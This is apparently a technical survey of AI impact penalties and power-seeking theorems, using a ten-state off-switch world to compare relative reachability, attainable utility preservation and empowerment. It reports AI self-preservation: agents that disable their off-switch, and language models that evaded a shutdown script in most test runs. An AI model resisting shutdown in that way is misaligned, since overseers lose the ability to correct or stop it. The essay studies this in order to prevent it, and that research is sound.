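Unlike a planner, a learning algorithm has to discover what lies outside the first room. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave that room, so changing its reward could not redirect it to the rest of the temple. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. It can get a key without leaving the first room but has to leave to get a sword. The trained agent may stay if the key is worth more than the sword, but it leaves if we swap the two values.

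Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They call the extension to real-world agents speculation. Their argument is still a reason to take little reassurance from weak agents that don't seek power. DQN, for example, stayed in the room because it couldn't find the way out.

They also call a procedure "stubborn" if it can't be retargeted because it makes the same choice whatever the parameter. A strong enough impact penalty makes an agent stubborn. In the ten-state world, with task rewards between 0 and 1 and an extra penalty of 1 per step in a room, no shuffle of the task rewards gives a far-sighted agent a reason to disable the switch. But the agent also won't do any task on that scale that requires it to stay on. With a penalty of 0.2, swapping the rewards of "off" and the best room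 changes the agent's choice only if those rewards differ by more than 0.2.

### Agents that learn their goals

A further complication is that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with that training, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

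The proof puts the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on and can't return to any state it saw in training. Shuffling the rewards of these unseen states doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data, so the shuffled goals remain in the set of compatible goals. We can therefore swap the rewards of the shutdown state and any state the agent could keep revisiting. If there are $n$ such revisitable states and the agent is far-sighted enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In the ten-state world, this fraction is again 8/9 if all ten states are new, "off" gives its reward only once and $\gamma$ is above 1/2.

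This is a concern for training an agent with an impact penalty. Even if the penalty is correct at every training step, training constrains the learned goal only in the situations it includes. For example, an agent that learned to walk around vases may not have learned to leave its off-switch alone.

The proof doesn't quite cover penalised goals. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, and subtracting a penalty can make rewards negative. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't fix this, because a running agent would collect the constant at every step and a deactivated one only once, which would itself favour staying on.

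The proof also assumes that the agent learns some goal, and that training picks it at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list both as simplifications that later work should relax. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, points out that the result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces the idealisation of optimality with that of training-compatibility. This seems right, since the compatible set may contain mostly shutdown-avoiding goals while training reliably picks one that does not avoid shutdown.

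Turner's own doubts go further. Turner also gave the verdict "practically irrelevant to alignment" in a note added on 16 May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier blog post about the theorems. Turner's reason was that the post presents a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. In Turner's view, reward is a signal that modifies the network during training, which affects how the agent generalises but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. The note refers readers to Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* instead, and describes the work on retargetability as treating reward more realistically. Turner had already told AXRP in 2021 that maximising an objective seemed an improper frame for producing the alignment properties we want.

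If a trained agent doesn't adopt its task reward as a goal, it might not adopt the penalty either. Turner's objection therefore equally weakens the claim that an impact penalty makes trained agents seek power and the hope that it stops them from doing so. The objection doesn't apply to a system that plans by explicitly computing the penalised reward, because the penalty is then part of what the system maximises.

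Experiments with language models show that training can produce resistance to shutdown, though none of these models had an impact penalty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, now superseded, evaded the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about catastrophic cases, since the test involved a single task and no serious harm. The test does suggest that how developers phrase an instruction can matter more than any count of possible goals.

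### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to using such theorems as evidence that AI will permanently disempower humanity. One of them, premise shifting, is that the theorems establish something weaker, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown or keep options open. One can concede the point about catastrophe, but the weaker claim is already important for impact penalties because a designer wants to know whether the agent will disable its off-switch.

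Thorstad's amorality objection is that the theorems describe agents with no moral understanding or motivation. Suppose someone can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling a good person's values would make one of the three harmful acts the best choice, but this is no reason to expect a good person to harm her. One can reply that understanding a moral reason doesn't guarantee acting on it. Impact penalties are also meant to protect against agents whose designers failed to give them the right values, so assuming good values would exclude the cases the penalties were designed for.

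The "wise fool" problem concerns the agent's psychology. Thorstad finds it odd to model a machine clever enough to overpower humanity as merely attaching rewards to states, unable to weigh reasons for and against shutdown. Retargetability partly answers this objection because it covers many procedures that don't maximise reward. And if a designer proposes to build an agent that maximises task reward minus a penalty, the simple model describes that proposal. The objection still applies where training produces an agent that reasons in a richer way.

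Designer neutrality bears most directly on impact penalties. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the reward, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. In a 2026 reworking of the argument, Thorstad objects that an agent is motivated to maximise its own values, and shuffled versions of those values have no influence on what it does. Those versions would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. According to Krakovna and Kramar, this could happen because training leaves the values of unseen states open. But they assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from those compatible with training, and Thorstad rejects that kind of assumption. Settling the dispute would take evidence about which goals training produces, which the theorems can't provide.

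Thorstad's remaining challenge, threat durability, concerns whether a simple technical change would remove the danger. It relies on the example of Dreamland, Thorstad's name for a large network of harmless states that replaces the single "off" state. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If they answer that a sophisticated agent would see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them alike, their argument depends on assumptions about what agents value rather than on counting states.

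### How the model divides the world

Dreamland is one case of a broader objection, that the results depend on how someone has modelled the environment. The state-action pairs above are another, where the majority shrank because the model listed some useless actions. A defender can reply that the modelling isn't arbitrary. Once engineers have built an agent, its design determines which states and actions it distinguishes, and the world determines how they connect. Whether "off" is one state or eight is then a factual question about a particular machine. This answers the charge that one can get any result by redrawing the diagram, but the result still depends on an engineering choice, and two reasonable designs may give different answers.

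For relative reachability, the choice affects the penalty as well as the theorem, because the penalty averages over states. In the ten-state world with a single "off" state, shutting down loses 9 states and disabling the switch loses 2, so a penalty that counts the states lost since the start favours disabling the switch. If eight connected states replace "off", an agent that shuts down loses the starting state and the eight rooms, while one that disables the switch loses the starting state and the eight "off" states. Both lose 9 of the 17 states, so the same penalty favours neither choice.

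### Power as a default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the claim that doesn't depend on rewards added up over time. The agent moves through a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose a branch that offers everything another branch offers and more. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals.

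However, Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what such agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent chooses between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first branch, where it is certain to be satisfied, because its chance on the second is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second branch, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 rather than 1/9. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on what the agent wants. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses, and Tarsney expects the theory to predict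 behaviour best in that range.

Tarsney briefly considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. If we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the general tendency to seek power may still hold. An impact penalty is an aversion that a designer adds deliberately, so we do know something about the agent. We then need to find out whether the penalty makes it averse to gaining abilities, losing them, or both.

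## How relative reachability treats gains and losses of options

Relative reachability penalizes an agent for losing options but does not reward it for gaining them, because the formula sets every gain to zero before averaging the losses. Without that step and the comparison with a baseline, the rest of the formula would reward the agent for having power.

### Reachability and the penalty formula

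Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount rate that applies only to reachability. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the agent's current state has reachability 1, a state three steps away has about 0.73, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever getting from $x$ to $y$ under any policy.

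The undiscounted version responds only to irreversible changes. If an agent breaks a vase and needs ten steps to restore the room, the undiscounted reachability of the room's earlier state is still 1, while at $\gamma_r = 0.9$ it falls to 0.35. Both versions measure distance only in steps, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would lose the agent a great deal of reward.

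If the agent is in state $x$ and would have been in state $x'$ under the baseline, the relative reachability penalty is

$$d_{RR}(x; x') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y} \max\left(0,\; R(x'; y) - R(x; y)\right)$$

For each state $y$, the formula takes the reachability of $y$ from the baseline state and subtracts its reachability from the agent's current state. A positive difference is a loss and counts in full, while a negative difference is a gain, which the maximum replaces with 0. The penalty is the average of the resulting values over all $|\mathcal{S}|$ states.

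The paper gives an example with two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. This world has four states: both vases whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. Suppose the agent has broken vase 1, and both vases would be whole if it had done nothing. The agent could reach all four states from that baseline, but now it can reach only its current state and the state with both vases broken. It has lost access to two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. The discounted penalty is $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, which is slightly smaller because one of the lost states was a step away from the baseline.

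Now suppose that vase 2 would have broken by default, but the agent's actions have left vase 2 whole and vase 1 broken. The agent can reach two states, as in the baseline, but it has lost the state in which only vase 2 is broken and gained the one in which only vase 1 is broken. The penalty is 1/4, whereas it would be 0 if gains could offset losses.

The average also makes the penalty grow with the damage. An older measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it gives the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both. Relative reachability gives 1/2 for one vase and 3/4 for both.

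### Average reachability is close to POWER

If a designer dropped the baseline and rewarded the agent for the average reachability of all states, the reward would be almost the same as Turner's POWER for the distribution of goals in which each goal is to be in some state $s$ and every state is equally likely.

To see this, take a goal that pays 1 for every step in $s$. An agent that is $n$ steps away and can stay in $s$ once it arrives will collect $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $\gamma^n$, which is the reachability of $s$, as Krakovna and colleagues show in an appendix. POWER leaves out the reward for the present state and multiplies by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ instead, so for any state $x$ in which the agent can stay,

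$$\mathrm{POWER}(x,\gamma) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{s \neq x} R(x;s)\right)$$

Average reachability is the same expression without the factor $1/\gamma$, and the difference disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the ten-state world, this kind of POWER is 0.8 in any room and 0.1 at "off". Average reachability is also 0.1 at "off". In a room, it is 0.73 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.8 without discounting.

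The two measures differ more for states the agent can only pass through. A state counts fully toward reachability if the agent can get there, whereas its contribution to POWER depends on how much time the agent can spend there. At the start of the ten-state world, undiscounted average reachability is 1 because the agent is already in the start state and can reach the other nine. POWER approaches only 0.9 because the agent has to leave the start state immediately.

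Turner's theorems usually establish that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most shuffled versions of a distribution. In this distribution, every state is equally likely to be the goal, so shuffling the states changes nothing and the result must hold for the distribution itself. Turner and colleagues prove this for every distribution that shuffling leaves unchanged. An agent rewarded for average reachability would therefore have a direct incentive to gain power, whatever its task.

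### What the comparison with a baseline changes

For any two numbers, $\max(a-b,\,0)$ equals $a - \min(a,b)$. The penalty can therefore be written as a difference between two averages:

$$d_{RR}(x; x') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} R(x';y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \min\left(R(x';y),\, R(x;y)\right)$$

With an inaction baseline, the agent can't influence the average on the left, which depends only on what would have happened had it done nothing. It can reduce the penalty only by increasing the average on the right, which is average reachability with each state's reachability capped at its baseline value. Once a state is as reachable as it is in the baseline, making it easier to reach doesn't reduce the penalty further.

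If an agent in a locked room picks up the key, it can reach everything outside. If it can also put the key back, it has not lost access to any states, so its undiscounted penalty is 0, the same as if it had left the key alone. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to take the key for its own sake and no reason to refuse it if the key would help with the task.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

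In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) arrive at the same capped average from the idea that side effects matter because we may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase matters, for example, because someone may later ask the agent to put flowers in it. Krakovna points out on AXRP that if nobody were ever going to use the room again, it wouldn't matter whether the vase was broken.

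They model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task. At each step the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$, and the future task is to reach a goal state drawn at random. The agent never actually carries out the future task. Instead, it receives an auxiliary reward for how well it could do so from its present state:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s_T) = \beta\,(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T), \qquad V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

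$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach that task's goal from $s$, and $\beta$ weights future tasks relative to the current one. In a terminal state the factor $1-\gamma$ becomes 1, since the current task has certainly ended. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the sum is average reachability.

This reward has no baseline and leads to interference. The paper formalizes Krakovna's test for interference as the requirement that, without the task reward, no policy should collect more auxiliary reward from the initial state than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

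The paper's smallest example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't go back, but the agent can act to keep it in $x_0$. Doing so preserves both future tasks, because the agent can still go to $x_1$ later, while letting the world move preserves only the task of reaching $x_1$. The agent has an incentive to interfere whenever $F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$, where $F(i)$ is the probability that the future task is to reach $x_i$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it would leave the world alone only if the future task were at least a hundred times as likely to be $x_1$ as $x_0$.

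### Capping the reward

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. When a future task comes up, both agents try to reach the goal from their own states. The real agent gets the reward only once both have arrived, so it has to wait if it arrives first. It gets no reward if the reference agent can never reach the goal.

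Suppose that the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the task is worth

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min\left(\gamma^{n},\, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

This is the same cap as in relative reachability, so the two methods create the same incentives in deterministic worlds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent five steps from a goal gets 0.59 if the reference agent is three steps away. If it finds a three-step route, it gets 0.73, and if it then finds a one-step route, it still gets 0.73.

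The paper's Proposition 2 states that in a deterministic environment, no policy collects more capped auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. For any future task at any step, the real agent has to wait for the reference agent, so it receives at most $\gamma^{n'}$. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it never keeps the reference agent waiting and receives exactly $\gamma^{n'}$. No other policy can do better on any task at any step, so none can do better in total. This holds for every distribution of future tasks, including one that gives heavy weight to tasks requiring the agent to be switched on.

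This condition rules out rewarding the agent for gains beyond the baseline or for preventing losses that would happen by default. It doesn't make the baseline policy uniquely best, since others can tie with it, and it applies only when there is no task reward. Daniel Filan raised the second limit on AXRP, pointing out that the condition specifies which policy should be best without a task but not how the penalty should rank the others. Once there is a task, the agent will usually choose one of the others. Krakovna agreed that this matters and had no good answer.

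A capped reward can therefore still favour acquiring some abilities. Suppose the agent's task is to make an omelette, and its description of the world doesn't distinguish one egg from another. After breaking the eggs, it loses reward at every step because it can no longer reach states with whole eggs. It could stop the loss by getting access to more eggs. The cap limits this incentive to restoring what the agent would have had by default, but if the loss is large, reversing it could still be worth a lot of activity.

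### When events are uncertain

The proof fails if outcomes depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues give an example in which the agent is in a room and, 10% of the time, a person comes in and knocks over a vase. The agent shouldn't stop the person, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when no one comes in.

The incentive to interfere returns if chance decides separately, for the real agent and for the reference agent, whether the person comes in. If the agent does nothing, each vase survives with probability 0.9, so both survive with probability 0.81. If the agent stops the person, its own vase always survives, so both survive with probability 0.9. Ignoring discounting, a future task that needs a whole vase is therefore worth 0.9 to an agent that interferes and 0.81 to one that doesn't.

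The agent gains by interfering because it might be compared with a reference agent that had better luck. The paper suggests giving both agents the same luck, so that the person comes in either in both cases or in neither. Doing nothing is then also worth 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. In a simulation, this only requires using the same random seed twice. In the real world, nobody can replay the same chance events with the agent doing nothing. Krakovna calls the solution unsatisfying on AXRP.

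### Results in small simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds, where the agent moves one square at a time and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent can take it off the belt. In Vase, the shortest path goes through a vase. In Box, a box blocks the way, and to take the fastest route the agent must push it into a corner and can't get it back out. In Soko-coin, the agent collects two or three coins in a grid with the same number of boxes, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't move them again.

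They compared the future-task reward, both with and without the cap, against a reward for reversibility and against no auxiliary reward. The reversibility reward is a special case of the future-task reward in which the only possible future task is to return to the starting state. They calculated the future-task reward exactly, as far as memory allowed, and also estimated it with a neural network. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode after training.

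| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no cap, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, capped, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, no cap, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, capped, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

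The cap makes a difference only in Sushi, the one world where something changes without the agent causing it. There, the exact uncapped agent takes the dish in every episode and the capped agent never does. With the neural network, the cap reduces interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

The reversibility agent also leaves the sushi alone, but only because it can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so its auxiliary reward is always 0. In Box and Soko-coin, any way of moving the box or collecting a coin also makes the starting state unreachable, so the auxiliary reward gives the agent no reason to avoid trapping the boxes.

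The neural network results are less reassuring. With three boxes, the agent still causes about one side effect per episode, compared with three when it has no auxiliary reward. These worlds also test only for interference and damage. In none of them can the agent make a large gain in ability that would help with its task, as it could by disabling an off-switch.

### The ten-state world

Krakovna and colleagues don't analyse the ten-state world, but their formulas are easy to apply to it. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had been off from the first step. The figures below use undiscounted reachability.

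| Measure | Disables the switch | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average reachability, no cap | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average reachability, capped at the baseline | 0 | 0.1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that disables the switch can reach eight of the ten states, while one that shuts down can reach only "off". Without the cap, the agent therefore has a strong reason to disable the switch, even if it has no task. With the cap, the eight rooms don't count, because an agent that had done nothing couldn't reach them. Only "off" counts, and an agent that disables the switch can no longer reach it, so an agent with no task lets itself be shut down.

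However, the penalty for disabling the switch is only 0.1. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each step in a particular room and $\beta = 1$, the agent gains 0.9 per step by staying on. Only a $\beta$ above 10 would deter it. For a very far-sighted agent whose task rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.1 per step reduces the share of tasks for which disabling the switch is optimal from 89% to 79%. Relative reachability therefore permits this gain in options but does not reward it. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with the penalty in an off-switch experiment using this baseline, and the agents disabled the switch.

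The usual way of choosing $\beta$ doesn't help. The future-task experiments used the highest value at which the agent could still complete its task. In the ten-state world, the agent can't do its task while switched off, so any $\beta$ that lets it complete the task also lets it disable the switch. This conflict is less severe if the agent has time to do something useful before shutdown.

The penalty also gets smaller as the world gets larger, because it is an average over all states. With a thousand rooms instead of eight, the agent would gain access to a thousand states and lose "off", and the penalty would fall from 0.1 to about 0.001.

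Even the 0.1 penalty has little to do with power. It applies because the agent makes "off" unreachable, but many machines that had disabled their off-switch could still turn themselves off. If the ten-state agent could go from any room to "off" whenever it chose, it could still reach every state that it could have reached by doing nothing, so the undiscounted penalty would be 0. At $\gamma_r = 0.9$ the penalty would be 0.01, because "off" would be one step away. The people who wanted to shut the agent down could no longer do so, but relative reachability measures only what the agent itself can reach.

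### Why not maximise empowerment?

Empowerment, the information-theoretic measure that Amodei and colleagues considered penalising, is closely related to average reachability. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that in a deterministic world it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in a fixed number of steps. With base-2 logarithms, an agent in one of the eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment and an agent at "off" has 0.

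Salge and colleagues propose empowerment as a general motivation for animals and robots that have no specific goal. They treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and write that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". This drive may be useful in a model of an animal, but in the ten-state world it leads the agent to disable its off-switch.

Krakovna and colleagues considered empowerment but decided against it. Maximising it would discourage irreversible damage but also encourage interference, as average reachability does. They then considered penalising only a fall in empowerment below the baseline, but empowerment depends on how many states the agent can reach, not which ones. If the agent destroyed the sushi on the belt and replaced it with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same, and it would receive no penalty for the sushi. In the two-vase world,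 breaking vase 1 when vase 2 would have broken by default leaves empowerment at 1 bit, whereas relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4. Disabling an off-switch would even raise empowerment, from 0 to 3 bits, so the penalty would be 0 instead of 0.1.

Turner and colleagues add that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of time horizon. In the ten-state world, this choice determines whether the agent has more empowerment at the start or in a room. With a one-step horizon, the agent at the start can reach only "off" or the first room, which gives it 1 bit, less than it would have in a room. With a two-step horizon, it can reach nine states, which gives it 3.17 bits, more than it would have in a room.

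Another weakness is that empowerment can count influence nobody has a use for. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot that can spend three steps either letting a person flip any of seven switches, which have no bearing on the person's four possible goals, or letting the person pursue those goals. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and no chance of achieving any goal. Letting the person pursue the goals gives 3.70 bits and certain success at whichever goal the person has. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

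*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise objects that empowerment does not account for whether people achieve their goals. Both papers concern the power of the people around an AI system, whereas relative reachability protects the agent's own options.

Relative reachability only partly avoids the problem of useless influence. It measures which states the agent can reach and weights them all equally, so each of the 128 arrangements of the seven switches would count as much as a state that somebody wants. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as protecting the agent's ability to reach "desirable states", but the formula doesn't distinguish those states from any others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a weight for each state and learning the weights from human feedback.

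## How attainable utility preservation treats gains and losses of power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, whereas relative reachability ignores gains. AUP therefore penalizes an agent for becoming better at some arbitrary goal, even if the agent has damaged nothing.

### The penalty, the scale and the coefficient

The designer gives the agent a finite set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which serve only to measure its abilities. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

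$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

where $\varnothing$ is the no-op. Each term compares how well the agent could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now with how well it could do if it did nothing now. In both cases the agent would pursue goal $i$ from the next step onwards.

The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because the two values compared in each term are then equal. With no task reward, an agent that does nothing forever scores zero, and no other policy can score higher. So AUP passes Krakovna's test for interference. The penalty alone gives the agent no reason to acquire abilities or to prevent their loss, but this does not show how strongly it deters gains that the task favours.

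To get the agent's full reward for an action, the designer subtracts a scaled version of this penalty from the task reward:

$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The scaling term is there because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the same policies optimal but also multiplies the penalty by ten. Dividing by SCALE cancels that factor. It doesn't cancel the effect of adding a constant to every reward, which raises SCALE without changing the penalty being divided. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which cancels both.

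The coefficient $\lambda$ weights the scaled penalty. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be misspecified. In most of their gridworlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so all its auxiliary Q-values fall to zero and PENALTY equals SCALE. Reaching the goal is therefore worth $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes its task. The experiments used a default $\lambda$ of 0.67.

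The limit of 1 depends on the task giving its reward only once. The earlier task in the ten-state world instead gives a reward of 1 per step in the room the agent first reaches. If the designer uses many auxiliary goals with random rewards between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$, disabling the switch changes an auxiliary Q-value by 3.44 on average, and the average Q-value for doing nothing is 5. The agent incurs a scaled penalty of $0.69\lambda$ once and gains future reward worth 9, so only a coefficient above 13 deters it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $0.81\lambda$ and the future reward is worth 99, so the coefficient has to exceed 122. The unscaled penalty and the task reward both grow with the agent's horizon, but scaling removes this growth only from the penalty.

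The result also depends on the reward that the auxiliary goals assign to being switched off, which a designer could easily choose without noticing. If they all assign zero instead of a random amount, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the average Q-value for doing nothing shrinks to 0.5, and the scaled penalty for disabling the switch rises from $0.69\lambda$ to $15.3\lambda$. The default coefficient of 0.67 is then enough to keep the switch intact.

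Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of AUP. Three changes to standard AUP produce it. First, the auxiliary set contains one goal for each state, which rewards the agent for being in that state, with the Q-values capped at 1 so that they behave like discounted reachability. Second, the penalty ignores increases. Third, the comparison is with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start, whereas the formula above compares only the latest action with doing nothing. Relative reachability therefore belongs to the AUP family of penalties, but the standard version of AUP penalizes gains, all of which relative reachability ignores.

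Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world, whereas AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal. The computation AUP requires therefore depends on how many goals are needed for good behaviour.

### Why random goals can work

Attainable utility preservation can work with surprisingly few auxiliary goals, and they can be random. In the gridworld called Options, as in Krakovna's Box, the shortest route to the goal traps a crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues gave the agent auxiliary goals that assigned every state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so none was specifically about crates. Five of these goals were enough to keep the agent from trapping the crate. If attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, one would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "leave the crate where you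 can move it".

Turner and colleagues explain this by saying that attainable utilities for different goals tend to change together. For example, they say that someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, even though hiking has little to do with flying. In Options, once the crate is stuck in the corner, the agent can't reach any state where the crate is elsewhere, and those states probably include some of the best ones for a randomly drawn goal.

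The ten-state world shows how unrelated rewards can produce related abilities. The eight rooms and "off" have independent random rewards, yet shutdown lowers the attainable reward for eight goals in nine. A penalty built on any one of those eight goals would register that loss.

Changes that the agent can undo affect all goals only slightly. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that if two states can each reach the other with certainty within $k$ steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = 3$ the limit is 2.7, whereas an irreversible change can alter a goal's value by up to 10. An AUP agent can therefore push a crate aside and put it back with only a small penalty.

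### From the penalty to POWER

If most attainable utilities rise together when an agent gains power, penalising changes in them should also penalise gaining power. An appendix to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, makes this precise with an averaged bound and concludes that AUP penalises both seeking POWER and decreasing it. The thesis does not convert the bound into Turner's POWER formula, but the conversion takes only a few lines.

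Take a goal $R$ that rewards states, and let $s_a$ be the state that action $a$ leads to. The reward for the present state is the same whatever the agent does, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a) - V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right]$$

Now average over goals. By the definition of POWER, the average optimal value of a state is its average reward plus $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times its POWER. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the average rewards are equal and cancel, which leaves

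$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right] = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta\text{POWER}$$

Here $\Delta\text{POWER}$ is the expected POWER after taking action $a$ minus the expected POWER after doing nothing. The penalty averages absolute changes, and an average of absolute changes is never smaller than the absolute value of the average change. So the expected penalty per auxiliary goal, before scaling, satisfies

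$$\mathbb{E}_R\left|\,Q_R(s,a) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)\,\right| \;\geq\; \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\left|\Delta\text{POWER}\right|$$

An agent can't increase or decrease its POWER without incurring at least this much expected penalty. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't compute POWER or know the concept.

For the ten-state world with uniform random rewards, the figures are as follows.

| $\gamma$ | Penalty for moving between rooms | Penalty for disabling the switch | Minimum implied by the change in POWER |
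|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.44 | 3.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 40.4 | 38.1 |

The last column refers to disabling the switch. Walking from one room to another leaves POWER unchanged, and its small penalty comes from the difference in reward on arrival. But for a short-sighted agent, the penalty for that walk is over half the penalty for disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in their gridworlds, where low values of $\gamma$ produced a substantial penalty on ordinary movement. The best value of $\gamma$ for the Options gridworld was about 0.996.

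For a very far-sighted agent, POWER and the penalty are easier to express as long-run average reward per step. Disabling the switch then raises POWER by 0.389 and incurs an expected penalty of 0.411 per auxiliary goal, before scaling. The two figures differ because one goal in nine has "off" as its best state and loses 0.1 on average when the agent disables the switch. The change in POWER subtracts that loss from the other goals' gains, while the penalty adds it to them.

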